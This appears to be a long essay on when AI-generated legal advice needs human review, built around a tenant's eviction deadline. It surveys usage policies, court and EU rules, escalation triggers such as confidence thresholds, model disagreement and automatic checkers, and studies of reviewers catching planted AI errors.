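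Anthropic does not require review when Claude gives general information, such as what a law says, without applying it to the individual's circumstances. It also exempts explanations of advice that a qualified person has already given, and internal research that is not itself the final recommendation.

Another exemption covers cases where the model applies a fixed rule or formula, without any judgement about the individual. A tool that adds 14 days to the date on a notice might qualify. But some notices carry a 14-day period and others a 28-day one, and deciding which kind the tenant has received looks much more like judgement.

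Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim or granting a public benefit, can also take effect without human review. Anthropic has no such exemption for welcome legal advice. The tenant's case suggests why, since the tenant would welcome the answer "28 days" whether or not it was correct.

The basic requirement predates its current wording. Anthropic's *Usage policy update* (2025) clarified that the high-risk requirements applied to output that reaches consumers, not to dealings between businesses. The 2026 version replaced seven broad categories with the 11 named areas, according to Rijo's *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers* (2026). Cornelißen's *Claudes neue Usage Policy* (2026) reports that Anthropic considers the duties themselves unchanged.

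Rijo also notes that Anthropic may now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the earlier wording referred to learning of one. The penalties, which range from a warning to loss of access, may deter a careless developer but do not compensate a tenant who has already lost their home.

OpenAI's policy leaves more room for interpretation than Anthropic's because it does not define "appropriate involvement". A developer might argue that a lawyer only needs to help design the tool and check a sample of its answers. Such systemic oversight would probably miss this tenant's answer. Under Anthropic's policy, someone would have to review the answer itself.

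OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes actions, including submissions, without human review in areas such as housing and law. An AI agent would therefore need human review to file the tenant's reply with the court. But OpenAI does not specify that the reviewer must be a lawyer, so the tenant's own approval might be enough.

### Asking the company's own chatbot

These policies matter a great deal to a housing charity that builds a chatbot for tenants, but they offer much less to a tenant who asks ChatGPT or Claude directly.

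OpenAI's current wording applies to people who build or offer tools that advise "others", so it does not cover a tenant asking about their own notice. The previous wording, from October 2025, was less clear. It prohibited using the service without a professional's involvement for tailored advice that requires a licence, and some lawyers celebrated it as a ban on legal advice from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government reported that they were mistaken. OpenAI said it had not changed the model's behaviour, and ChatGPT would still give legal advice and draft contracts. *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, also advised that users could still ask for legal advice.

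The position is less clear for Claude. Anthropic's policy applies to everyone who submits input, including individuals using its apps, and does not expressly exempt people asking about their own case. Read literally, it could require the tenant to arrange a professional review of an answer they have already seen. The more natural reading is that the duty falls on someone who uses Claude to advise or decide about another person.

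That reading fits the consumer terms, under which users accept that they should not rely on any output without independently confirming its accuracy. This leaves the tenant to confirm the answer, though they asked the chatbot because they did not know it. The terms bar users from relying on the service at all to buy or sell securities, but contain no equivalent restriction on legal advice.

A charity that uses Claude to advise tenants must have a qualified person review each tailored answer, but a tenant can apparently get the same answer from Claude directly without any review. There is some reason to ask more of the charity, because tenants may assume that a housing charity has checked what it sends them. However, if review makes the charity's service slow, tenants may go straight to Claude and lose the protection of review.

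Brenda Leong, a director at the law firm ZwillGen, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI intended its 2025 wording to shift as much responsibility as possible to the user. Whatever the companies intend, responsibility lies largely with the user when someone asks their chatbots directly.

### Rules for lawyers and court filings

Opinion 512 lets the amount of checking vary with the tool and the task. According to Williams, a lawyer may verify less when earlier testing of a tool gives a "reasonable basis for relying on its results". This is sensible, since a summary of a letter needs less scrutiny than a court deadline. But the opinion covers lawyers' own work, so it protects a tenant whose lawyer uses AI but not one who relies on AI alone.

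Part 161, which took effect on 1 June 2026, includes a model rule that covers people without lawyers and that individual judges may adopt. Where a judge has adopted it, a tenant who uses AI to write and sign their own court document must review it as carefully as a lawyer would, even if they have no legal qualifications. By signing, the tenant certifies that they have done this review, and the court may impose sanctions if they have not.

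The model rule mainly protects the court from bad filings. It would not catch the tenant's mistake, because a tenant who believes they have 28 days may file nothing until it is too late. New York's interim policy for judges and court staff treats general-purpose AI tools as unsuitable for legal research and writing. The state therefore discourages trained staff from a use that it allows untrained litigants, provided the litigants check the result.

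### Unauthorised practice of law

Laws against practising law without a licence could go further and bar a company from offering legal advice through a chatbot at all. In the United States, each state defines legal practice for itself, and Davis told Bloomberg Government that states often define it simply as what lawyers do.

Older cases give limited guidance. In 1967 a court convicted a non-lawyer over a best-selling book of estate-planning advice, but the conviction was later overturned on free speech grounds. In 2014 the South Carolina Supreme Court found that LegalZoom, a website that prepares legal documents, was not practising law, because it helped customers complete forms using information they supplied. A chatbot that explains eviction law in general terms resembles the book, but one that reads a tenant's notice, decides which law applies and states a deadline does more than help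 fill in a form.

In a 2026 suit against OpenAI, Nippon Life's American subsidiary alleged that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a former claimant try to reopen a settled dispute. The complaint came from the user's opponent. An opponent may have good reason to object to many poor filings, but it has little stake in whether the user gets better advice.

Unlike a review requirement, a ban would stop the chatbot from giving correct deadlines as well as wrong ones. It also would not supply a lawyer to replace the chatbot. England and Wales are more permissive, reserving certain work, such as conducting litigation, for authorised people but letting others give general legal advice. A trained adviser at a housing charity there could therefore be qualified to review an answer under Anthropic's policy without being a solicitor.

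### What EU law covers

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for some contracts, decisions that the law authorises and explicit consent. It could help a tenant whose landlord let software decide whether to evict them.

Article 22 is a poor fit for the chatbot's answer because the tenant decides what to do with it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score, so an output that only informs someone else's decision can fall under Article 22. But the lender uses the score to decide about the applicant, whereas the tenant uses the chatbot's answer to decide for themselves.

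The AI Act reserves most of its requirements for high-risk systems. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere et al., 2026) explains that Article 6 and two annexes define these systems, which include some used in recruitment, education and migration. For the justice system, the list covers AI intended to help courts research and apply the law, and similar uses in alternative dispute resolution. A chatbot that advises the public is not on the list, so Article 14 most likely does not apply to the tenant's chatbot.

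The Act originally scheduled these duties to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for the listed uses, until December 2027 at the latest. The delay would affect recruiters and courts, but would matter little to a tenant using a chatbot that falls outside the list.

Even for high-risk systems, Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. Providers must make oversight possible and enable the people doing it to remain aware of automation bias. *Automation bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that this focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the organisation using a system sets each reviewer's caseload, and a warning from the provider will not give that reviewer more time.

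Explicit training on automation bias only partly helped the students in Skitka's flight simulator experiments, which is another reason to doubt that awareness is enough. Laux and Ruschemeier question whether the Act should regulate the risk directly instead of only requiring awareness. They propose technical standards that draw on research into automation bias and hold both providers and the organisations using their systems accountable.

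### The access-to-justice objection

Compulsory review works only if there are enough reviewers. Low-income Americans get too little help or none with an estimated 92% of their civil legal problems, which suggests that there are not enough lawyers to do it. If a lawyer must read every answer before a service can send it, the number of available lawyers limits the number of answers. Tenants who cannot afford a lawyer might then lose the chatbot's help as well.

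Suppose 1,000 tenants need to know a deadline, the AI is right in 90% of cases, and reviewers can check 200 answers and catch every mistake in them. Suppose also that 40% of tenants who get no answer find the right deadline themselves. If a reviewer must check every answer before a tenant receives it, 200 tenants receive the right deadline and 320 of the other 800 find it themselves, for a total of 520. If the AI answers everyone without review, 900 tenants have the right deadline. If it answers everyone and reviewers check 200 answers at random in time to correct them, an average of 920 tenants have the right deadline.

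In this invented example, compulsory review helps the 800 tenants no reviewer can reach only if they would do better without the AI's advice than with it, and the disagreement depends on whether they would.

Some evidence suggests that people without lawyers benefit from AI. Williams reports that it can make an otherwise incoherent court filing readable, although it can also introduce fabricated or overstated legal authority. Some judges have found that it improves the organisation of these filings but not the arguments. Legal aid organisations are also adopting it quickly. In a 2024 survey in Illinois, 90% of legal aid professionals reported little or no AI use, and a year later 74% reported using it. This suggests that a strict review rule would affect services already in use, though it doesn't prove that clients get better results.

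Restrictions may also fail to stop people from using AI. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who co-heads the AI practice at Holtzman Vogel, told Bloomberg Government that OpenAI's 2025 terms would mainly hurt people representing themselves, because they would keep using ChatGPT for legal advice. A restriction could leave them with the same advice and a weaker claim if the advice went wrong.

### Replies to the objection

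Supporters of compulsory review can answer that wrong advice is sometimes worse than none. A tenant without an answer knows they still need one, and may call the court or reply immediately to be safe, but a tenant who has read "28 days" has no reason to do either. The example above counts only whether tenants know the deadline, not whether they meet it.

This could change the result. When the AI answers everyone without review, 100 tenants get the wrong deadline and might all miss the real one. When every answer needs review, most tenants (480) never learn the deadline, but some will reply in time anyway. If fewer than 100 of the 480 miss it, compulsory review protects more people. That seems optimistic for people facing eviction with no help, but it is not impossible, and it is more plausible if the AI is less accurate.

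Another concern is fairness. Williams cites research finding that the risks of legal AI are concentrated among people in lower courts and those least able to judge how far to trust an answer. If governments treated unreviewed AI as good enough to replace legal aid, poorer people could be left permanently with advice that nobody checks. That risk is a strong reason to fund more reviewers, but a much weaker reason to withhold advice from a tenant while there are none.

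Review could also let scarce lawyers help more tenants. If checking an answer takes ten minutes and advising from scratch takes an hour, a lawyer can help six tenants in an hour instead of one. Trained advisers who are not lawyers could do some of the work where the law allows. But the saving depends on a quick check being good enough. A reviewer who has to read the notice, ask about the tenancy and look for missing warnings may need most of the hour.

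A more promising approach is to require review only for recommendations where a mistake would be serious, which would free reviewers from questions about £100 cleaning charges. But many of the legal problems of people on low incomes concern their home, benefits or children, and reviewers would soon run out of time again if every question on those subjects counted as high-stakes. The stakes must therefore be judged for each answer rather than by subject, because a question about eviction can be harmless while a mistake about a form can lead to someone losing their home.

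A similar proposal would let AI give legal information freely but require review for legal advice. For example, "Tenants who receive this type of notice have 14 days to reply" is information, while "you have 14 days to reply" is advice. The distinction helps a company stay within its policy and perhaps within the law on unauthorised practice, but it does not reliably separate safe answers from dangerous ones. Tenants who receive only the general statement still have to work out which type of notice they have, and if they get it wrong, they can miss the deadline even though the statement was accurate.

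The objection is therefore convincing against a rule that every tailored legal answer must wait for a lawyer, but less so against reviewing the few answers where a mistake would be hard to undo and a reviewer is available in time. When no reviewer is available, the service should normally give its best answer, say what it could not confirm and suggest the safest course, because withholding an answer can also harm the user.

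### Four versions of the tenant's question

How this works in practice can be seen in four questions the tenant might ask about the same eviction.

If a tenant asks what an eviction notice is and what usually happens after someone gets one, the AI should answer. The question is general, and a small mistake about the usual process is unlikely to determine what the tenant does. The answer should mention that deadlines vary and can be short, since the tenant may not think to ask about them. Anthropic would treat this as general information, so even a charity's chatbot could answer without review.

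When a tenant asks an AI to help write to their landlord for more time to pay, the AI should answer with a warning. The tenant can read the draft before sending it, knows what they can afford and can usually send a correction. The main danger is that the AI leaves out something important, because the tenant may assume that the letter also counts as a reply to the court. The AI should explain that it does not, and that the tenant should get advice before admitting to a disputed debt. This is more useful than a general notice that AI can make mistakes, because the tenant learns which mistake to avoid. A charity using Claude might still need to have the letter reviewed if it counts as a legal document or as advice on a specific legal matter.

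If a tenant asks an AI how long they have to reply to a notice that gives no deadline, a person should review the answer before the tenant receives it. The tenant cannot easily check the figure, may plan everything around it and could lose their home if it is wrong, while a housing lawyer who sees the notice can probably settle the question quickly. In the meantime, the AI should tell the tenant to treat the notice as urgent, keep the envelope and prepare a reply, because these steps make sense whether the period is 14 or 28 days.

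A tenant asks, "I got the notice 13 days ago and nobody can advise me until Monday. What should I do today?" The stakes are higher here than in any of the other questions, but the AI should still answer, with a warning, because if the deadline is tomorrow, waiting for a reviewer could cause the harm that review is meant to prevent. The safest advice is to assume the shorter deadline, contact the court today and send a reply if the court's rules allow it. Replying early will usually harm the tenant much less than replying late. Anthropic's policy has no exemption for urgency, so a charity using Claude would need a duty adviser to review the answer the same day, or would have to limit the chatbot to general information.

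These questions are easy to sort only when the tenant gives all the relevant facts. Someone who asks what usually happens after an eviction notice may have received one 13 days ago and not mentioned it.

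## Selecting the cases to escalate

A service that answers thousands of questions a day can't have people sort them all by hand, so it needs triggers, which are rules or signals that send an answer to a reviewer without anyone reading it first. The selection rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the triggers send to a reviewer. Escalating every answer gives a selection rate of 100%, so the difficulty is catching the wrong ones while escalating few answers overall.

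The usual triggers for escalation are the subject of the question, the user's request, the model's confidence, disagreement between models, a flag from an automatic checker and random sampling. How good a trigger has to be depends on how likely an error must be to justify a review.

### When a review is worth its cost

The previous section estimated the loss that a review prevents by multiplying the probability of an error (*p*), the loss if nobody catches it (*L*) and the probability that the reviewer does. Call that last probability the catch rate, *d*, and let *c* now stand for the cost of a review. A review is worth its cost when

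*p* × *L* × *d* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / (*L* × *d*).

Suppose a review costs £40, a missed deadline costs the tenant £5,000 and the reviewer catches half of all errors. The service should then escalate any answer about the deadline that has more than a 1.6% chance of being wrong, which includes an answer it is 98% sure is right. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 1.0%. For a £200 dispute over a cleaning charge and a reviewer who catches half of all errors, the threshold is 40%, so the service can send even a fairly doubtful answer without review.

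*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) proves a version of this rule for a reviewer who never makes mistakes. The system should escalate when its probability of being right is below 1 − *c*/*L*, which is 99.2% in the deadline example. The paper also shows that a constant bias in the system's confidence shifts the threshold by the same amount. If the system overestimates its chance of being right by two percentage points, it will escalate only when the true chance is below 97.2%, and will let through answers with up to a 2.8% chance of error instead of 0.8%.

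The simple rule leaves out the errors that a reviewer adds. If the reviewer who catches 80% of errors also changes one right answer in 200 to a wrong one, the threshold rises from 1.0% to about 1.6%. The effect is larger if the reviewer ignores the AI's answer and works from scratch. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) derives a threshold for that situation, although its "senior" is a stronger model, not a person. If the senior is right with probability *q*, the system should escalate when its own chance of being right is below *q* − *c*/*L*. If the lawyer is right 95% of the time, the deadline answer should be escalated only if its chance of being wrong is above 5.8%.

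The calculation also omits delay, which Shaikh counts as part of the cost of escalating. If waiting for the lawyer gives the tenant a 1% chance of missing the deadline, it adds an expected £50 to the £40 cost of review, and the threshold for the reviewer who catches 80% rises from 1.0% to 2.25%. For a tenant with one day left, waiting could easily cost more than the review would save. The delay also depends on how many other cases are waiting. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) addresses this problem by studying experts who become overloaded.

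The rule also adds the cost of a review, which the service pays, to the loss from an error, which falls mostly on the tenant. *LLM Performance Predictors* (Bachar, Levi and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar rule to content moderation and estimated the cost of an error from the customers the business would lose. On that basis, a review cost about 64% as much as an error. A chatbot company that reasoned the same way about eviction would escalate far too few cases, because it may lose only one subscription when a tenant loses a home.

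### Selective prediction and learning to defer

In 1970 C. K. Chow showed that the best rule for a pattern-recognition system is to refuse to classify an input when the probability of the most likely class falls below a threshold, which depends on how harmful errors and refusals are. Researchers now call this approach selective prediction. The system answers fewer questions in exchange for a lower error rate on those it does answer.

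Suppose a service produces 1,000 answers, 30 of them wrong, and sends the 100 least confident answers to a lawyer. These include 21 of the errors, so the other 900 answers contain nine, an error rate of 1%. If the service sends the 300 least confident answers instead, these might include 27 errors, leaving three among the other 700, or about 0.4%. The share of errors sent to the lawyer rises from 70% to 90%, but the lawyer has three times as many answers to read.

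The service can choose the threshold by having experts label a sample of answers as right or wrong. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that estimates the error rate above each possible threshold, adds a margin for chance and picks the most permissive threshold that meets a target. This keeps the error rate within the target with high probability, provided that future questions resemble the sample. A change in the law could suddenly break that condition. Even if the overall error rate is 1%, the rate may be much higher for tenants with an unusual type of tenancy.

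Confirming that the error rate is below a low target takes many labeled answers. If a lawyer checks 300 answers above the threshold and finds no errors, the true error rate could still be close to 1%, the rate at which escalation begins in one of the deadline examples.

Unlike a confidence threshold, learning to defer takes account of how good the reviewer is. Early papers on it include Madras and colleagues (2018) and Mozannar and Sontag (2020). The system uses past cases to learn which kinds the model tends to get right and which kinds the human does. Suppose an AI gets 5% of eviction deadlines and 5% of interest calculations wrong, and a housing lawyer catches 90% of the wrong deadlines but only 30% of the wrong calculations. A confidence threshold might treat both kinds of answer alike, but a system that had learned to defer would send the lawyer mostly deadlines. In effect, it estimates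 *d* separately for each kind of case.

Selecting cases well may also require accounting for reviewers getting tired. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) point out that most earlier work assumes a fixed level of human reliability. Their system also uses the reviewer's recent results, and it made better decisions than earlier methods on image classification, medical diagnosis and hate speech detection. To use such a system, a legal service would need records of many cases showing whether the AI was right and whether the lawyer was right, and few services have them.

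A simpler option is to let the language model decide when to escalate. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They told each model how accurate a prediction of that kind was likely to be, then asked whether to act on it or escalate. GPT-5-mini escalated half the time when the accuracy was about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, escalated half the time when it was about 91%. A developer who swapped one for the other could drastically change the amount of human review without meaning to.

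Training can correct this. The researchers trained a small Qwen model to compare the expected costs step by step, and it then made almost every decision correctly when the prompt stated the accuracy. When the prompt didn't, the model used a made-up figure, and about 84% of its decisions were correct. Models can therefore learn the arithmetic of escalation quite easily, but estimating *p* is hard.

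### Subject-matter rules and users' requests

A subject-matter rule escalates every answer on a listed topic, such as court deadlines, without estimating *p* for each one. Its main advantage over the other triggers is that a wrong answer of "28 days" reaches the lawyer even if the AI stated it confidently. The rule is expensive because the lawyer must also review all the correct deadlines.

The list can reflect where models do badly as well as what is at stake. Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy was 81% in labour law but 71% in procedural and administrative law. The tenant's question about replying to a court is procedural. The models had no internet access, so a system that looks up current rules may do better. A service could run the same kind of test on its own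 system.

A subject rule fails when the system does not recognise the subject. A tenant might ask, "Can I go away for three weeks after getting this letter?" This is a question about a deadline, but it does not mention one. Applying the rule to the answer as well as the question would help if the answer were "Yes, you have 28 days to reply", which states a deadline, but not if it were "Yes, enjoy your trip."

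A user's request is the easiest trigger to build. Someone who presses a button marked "Ask a person" may also explain what is worrying them. But the button helps only users who have doubts, and Yazan and colleagues found no sign that people check wrong answers more often than right ones.

Doubt may also come from bad experiences. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, asked 380 Indian law students how often they verified AI citations. Students who had come across several fabricated citations averaged 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had seen none. The survey cannot establish which came first, since students who verify more will also find more fabrications. Still, a tenant asking a first legal question has had no such experience and is unlikely to press the button for human review.

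### Why confidence misses confident errors

Confidence is an attractive trigger for escalation because it is easy to obtain and varies from answer to answer. A developer can ask the model how sure it is, or calculate a score from the probabilities it assigned to the words it produced. The score is useful in two ways. It can rank answers, so that wrong ones tend to score lower than right ones, and it can be calibrated, so that answers given 90% confidence are right 90% of the time.

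A score can rank answers by how likely they are to be correct without giving accurate probabilities. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) asked a model to estimate its chance of resolving each of 87 open mathematical problems. Its estimates averaged 62%, but it resolved only 10% of the problems. Still, when a problem it resolved was paired with one it did not, the resolved problem had the higher estimate about 71% of the time. A service could use such scores to decide which answers a lawyer should read first, but not as values of 1 − *p*.

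In early 2026, John and colleagues audited three consumer AI systems on 60 scenarios in Indian contract law, asking for a verdict and a confidence score from 1 to 10 on each. Their main measure was the share of all cases in which the verdict was wrong and the confidence was 9 or 10.

| System | Wrong verdicts out of 60 | Wrong with confidence of 9 or 10 | High-confidence error rate | Errors that a threshold of 9 would escalate |
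|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 7 | 4 | 6.7% | 3 of 7 |
| Perplexity (Sonar) | 14 | 9 | 15.0% | 5 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 19 | 19 | 31.7% | 0 of 19 |

The last column is calculated from their counts. Escalating every answer with a confidence below 9 would have caught fewer than half of ChatGPT's errors and none of Meta AI's. One of Perplexity's errors, very close to the tenant's, was to invent a seven-day period where the statute requires 30 days' notice.

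These rates probably overstate the problem in ordinary use. Each system was prompted to act as a senior judge and give a definitive verdict, which may have encouraged high scores. Ten of the scenarios tested a recent change in the law, where all three systems did worst. The figures are imprecise because there were only 60 cases. A high-confidence error rate also does not measure calibration, because it leaves out how often confident answers were right.

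*Commit or Abstain?* (2026) provides better evidence on a current model. In a pilot with 1,000 test items, GPT-6 Luna had to choose the correct legal holding (what a court decided) from a list, or abstain if none was correct. When no option was correct, it still chose one 60% of the time, with an average confidence of 91%. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, was 0.29, compared with 0.07 and 0.08 for two specialised decision models on the same items.

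In the pilot, rejecting every answer that GPT-6 Luna gave with less than 90% confidence cut its wrong choices to about the same level as using a decision model as a veto. Its confidence was therefore informative, but the researchers needed labelled answers to find the threshold, and an ordinary chatbot does not state its confidence unless someone asks.

Newer models are better calibrated on some tasks, but the improvement does not reliably carry over to others. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) found smaller calibration errors for recent Claude models than for older ones. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was within 0.1 percentage points of its accuracy. On question answering in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), the same model was about 98% confident and about 82%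 accurate, while Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated when the evidence was clean and mildly overconfident when it was buried. A service that wants to use model confidence for eviction questions therefore has to measure calibration on those questions.

How well a model's confidence matches its accuracy also depends on the difficulty of the question. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025. Average confidence was 88%, but accuracy was 79%. The models were most overconfident on hard questions, including logic problems from the LSAT, and underconfident on easy ones. A single confidence threshold for escalation would therefore send the lawyer too many easy questions and too few hard ones.

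The training that turns a language model into an assistant seems to contribute to overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that calibration was worse after this training. It also found that a model gives a better calibrated estimate of whether its answer is right if the developer presents the answer as though the user had written it. This takes one extra query, so a service that uses stated confidence should at least try it.

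Bachar and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict when a content-moderation model was wrong, using the moderation model's word probabilities, its stated confidence and whether it had reported missing evidence or an unclear policy. This gave a better balance of accuracy and cost than any single measure they tested. Their best threshold was close to 50% confidence, because a review cost more than half as much as an error. The tenant's case, however, needs a predictor that can distinguish a 98% chance of being right from a 99.5% chance, which is much harder to learn and to test.

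### Disagreement between models

A service can also put the question to several models and escalate when their answers differ. If a second model answers "14 days", the system can send the tenant's question to a lawyer because the models disagree, which it could not have learned from the first model's confidence.

This fails when the models make the same mistake, and they often do. In the Colombian test, models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among all 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors are more alike among accurate models and among models from the same developer. Using models from different developers should therefore help, but if many websites give an outdated 28-day period, models from every developer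 may repeat it.

Agreement between models is still evidence that an answer is right. All 15 models were right on 95 of the Colombian questions and all were wrong on only five, so at least 95% of the unanimous answers were right. But the models split on the other 205 of the 305 questions, so a lawyer who reviewed every split would have read two-thirds of the answers. Some of the 15 models were old or small. Two strong models would disagree less often, which would leave the lawyer less to read, but more of their shared errors would go unreviewed.

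Asking one model the same question many times is a cheaper but weaker way to select cases for review. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) examined 50 samples per question from several versions of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025. On difficult science questions, when at least 80% of samples from the full-size model agreed, the majority answer was wrong 48% of the time. A smaller check on newer Claude models found the same kind of overconfidence. Repetition mainly detects answers that vary by chance, and a model that has learned a wrong deadline, for example, will probably repeat it every time.

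### Automatic checkers

A checker examines an answer after the AI has written it. Some checkers are ordinary software that compares a number with a table, while others are AI agents that search for sources. A checker that rewards relevance could favour incorrect answers, because in the Colombian study the models whose written answers scored higher for relevance tended to score lower for correctness.

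Citations are among the easier things to check, because there is a source to compare them with. For *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) built a benchmark at Princeton from 1,300 passages. Most came from real court briefs in which the researchers had planted errors. Some citations were to cases that did not exist, while others had the wrong case name, page number, quotation or account of what the court decided. The AI agents being tested could search legal databases and the web.

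GPT-5, released in 2025, found 84.4% of the errors (its recall), but only 40.8% of its flags were correct (its precision). Its F1 score, which combines recall and precision, was 55.0%. Anthropic's Claude Code agent, using the newer Opus 4.8 model, had a higher F1 score of 68.8%, with higher precision (76.1%) but lower recall (62.8%).

Half of the passages from briefs in the benchmark contained an error. If errors were rarer than that, false alarms would be a larger share of the flags. Suppose a checker flags 80% of bad citations and 10% of good ones. If a quarter of citations are bad, 73% of its flags are correct, but only 30% are correct if one in 20 citations is bad.

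For high-stakes advice, though, reviewing false alarms is often worth the cost. In the example with a £5,000 loss and a 50% catch rate, if 40.8% of flagged answers are wrong, a £40 review prevents an average loss of £1,020. Even 2% precision would justify the review, unless a long run of false alarms made the lawyer less careful. Missed errors matter much more than false alarms, so GPT-5 would be the better trigger despite its lower F1 score. For a £200 dispute, a review at 40.8% precision would prevent an average loss of £41, barely more than it costs.

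Detection also depends on the type of error. GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misrepresented decisions, but only 52.8% of the wrong page numbers, many of which it could not check without a commercial database. Gaps in free databases also caused false alarms. Of 132 correct citations missing from CourtListener, a free collection of American court opinions, GPT-5 flagged 25% as fabricated and Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. In the categories the researchers examined, more than a third of the errors GPT-5 missed were ones it had not finished checking when it reached its 30-step limit. Newer models would probably do better, but they would still need access to the sources.

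None of this helps much if the tenant's answer contains no citation. A table of reply periods would be more useful here, because software could compare "28 days" with the entry for that type of notice. *Human Oversight-by-Design for Accessible Generative IUIs* (Jerry, Moreno and Martínez, 2026) proposes a similar check for medication instructions. Its design sends an instruction for human review if it contradicts the patient's medication data, omits a known warning or scores poorly for readability. The researchers have not yet tested the design with users.

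### Checking for what is missing

Checkers are much worse at noticing omissions than additions or changes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, tested AI judges that compare a clinical note with a transcript of the consultation. They created pairs of notes that were identical except for one error and recorded how often the judge gave the flawed note a lower score, counting ties as half, so guessing would give 50%. Across eight designs, the figure was 79–94% when the error added or altered something, but 50–63% when it removed something.

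Fox and colleagues argue that a judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing to check, because an omission leaves no text. Rewording the question, taking several votes and optimising the prompt did not produce a usable detector. Having the AI list the facts in the transcript and then check the note for each one helped. One version found 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete notes. Another found 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%.

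Even the better version missed more than 60% of the flawed notes. The eight basic designs ran on one family of models with reasoning turned off, which may have hurt their performance. Two of the designs, run on a Gemini model with reasoning, were again worse at detecting omissions than other errors, though one of them detected about a fifth of the omissions with few false alarms.

A legal service can use the same method with a list lawyers have written in advance. The list might require any answer about replying to an eviction notice to state the deadline, where to send the reply, how to send it and what happens if it is late. The checker would look for each item separately. This could catch an answer that gives the correct 14 days but does not say that the reply must go to the court. A general question about completeness might well miss that omission. The method would not catch the omission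 of anything the lawyers had not thought to list.

### What random sampling adds

Random sampling is a poor way to protect any particular tenant. If a lawyer reviews a random 2% of answers, 98 out of 100 wrong answers go out unreviewed. Random sampling is still useful because it does not depend on the system detecting anything unusual, so it can reveal the errors that every other trigger misses.

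Suppose the other triggers leave 10,000 answers unflagged, and a lawyer checks a random 300 of them and finds that three are wrong. The best estimate is that 1% of the 10,000, or about 100, are wrong, although the true number could plausibly be between about 20 and 290. If the lawyer misses some errors, the estimate is too low. Without the sample, the service would know only about the errors it had flagged. If its triggers missed many others, it could wrongly conclude that errors were rare.

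The sample also supplies the labelled answers needed to set a confidence threshold or train an error predictor. It should include high-confidence answers, because those will be sent to users without review once a threshold is in place. It also makes sense to sample more heavily from high-stakes topics, as long as the service adjusts for this when it estimates the overall error rate.

### Facts the user never mentioned

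All of these triggers can fail when the tenant leaves something out. Suppose 70% of notices matching the tenant's description have a 28-day period and the other 30% have a 14-day period. The tenant does not say which type they have, and the AI answers "28 days". That answer would be wrong for 30% of the tenants who ask this question, far above the 1.6% threshold, but nothing in the text distinguishes them from the other 70%.

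A second model would read the same incomplete question and could give the same answer. A citation checker might confirm that the statute exists and provides a 28-day period for some notices. Fox and colleagues' method would not help either, because it compares the note with the transcript, and the missing fact is not in the conversation. Manrique and colleagues found a similar problem in their benchmark, where several of the hardest questions concerned a government resolution missing from the prompt, and almost every model got them wrong.

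The AI may at least be able to tell when information is missing, and Bachar and colleagues used an AI's reports of missing information as one of their signals. It is safer not to rely on this. Before giving a deadline, the service could require either a photograph of the notice or the type of notice, the date it arrived and the type of tenancy. If any required information were still missing after the AI had asked for it, the service would send the question to a person.

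Required questions cover only the facts their designer thought to ask about. They would not prompt the business owner in Davies's example to mention her email to the supplier unless the designer had foreseen that such an email could matter. Users also make mistakes, and a tenant who says the notice came "about two weeks ago" could be off by a day in either direction. A housing lawyer might call to check the date, but a lawyer who sees only the question and the answer, and cannot contact the tenant, lacks the exact date just as the AI does.

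## What reviewers catch and miss in experiments

Suppose a housing lawyer receives the tenant's question along with the AI's answer of 28 days. The tenant's chance of getting the right date then depends on the lawyer's catch rate, which the examples above assumed to be 50% or 80%. Researchers can measure actual catch rates by putting known mistakes into AI output, asking professionals to check it and counting the mistakes that get through. Most of this research is on doctors, and some of it suggests a catch rate of only about a third.

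### Doctors and planted errors

In 2025 Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 messages from fictional patients, each with a reply drafted by AI. The physicians could edit each draft before "sending" it. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One got the name of a medicine wrong, and another gave outdated advice about COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The last treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

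The PcMED Project's summary *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal Messages?* describes an experiment in which 20 physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, including four with errors. At least 13 of the physicians missed each error. The average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts, and only one corrected all four. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians said the drafts were trustworthy and 75% said they were safe to use.

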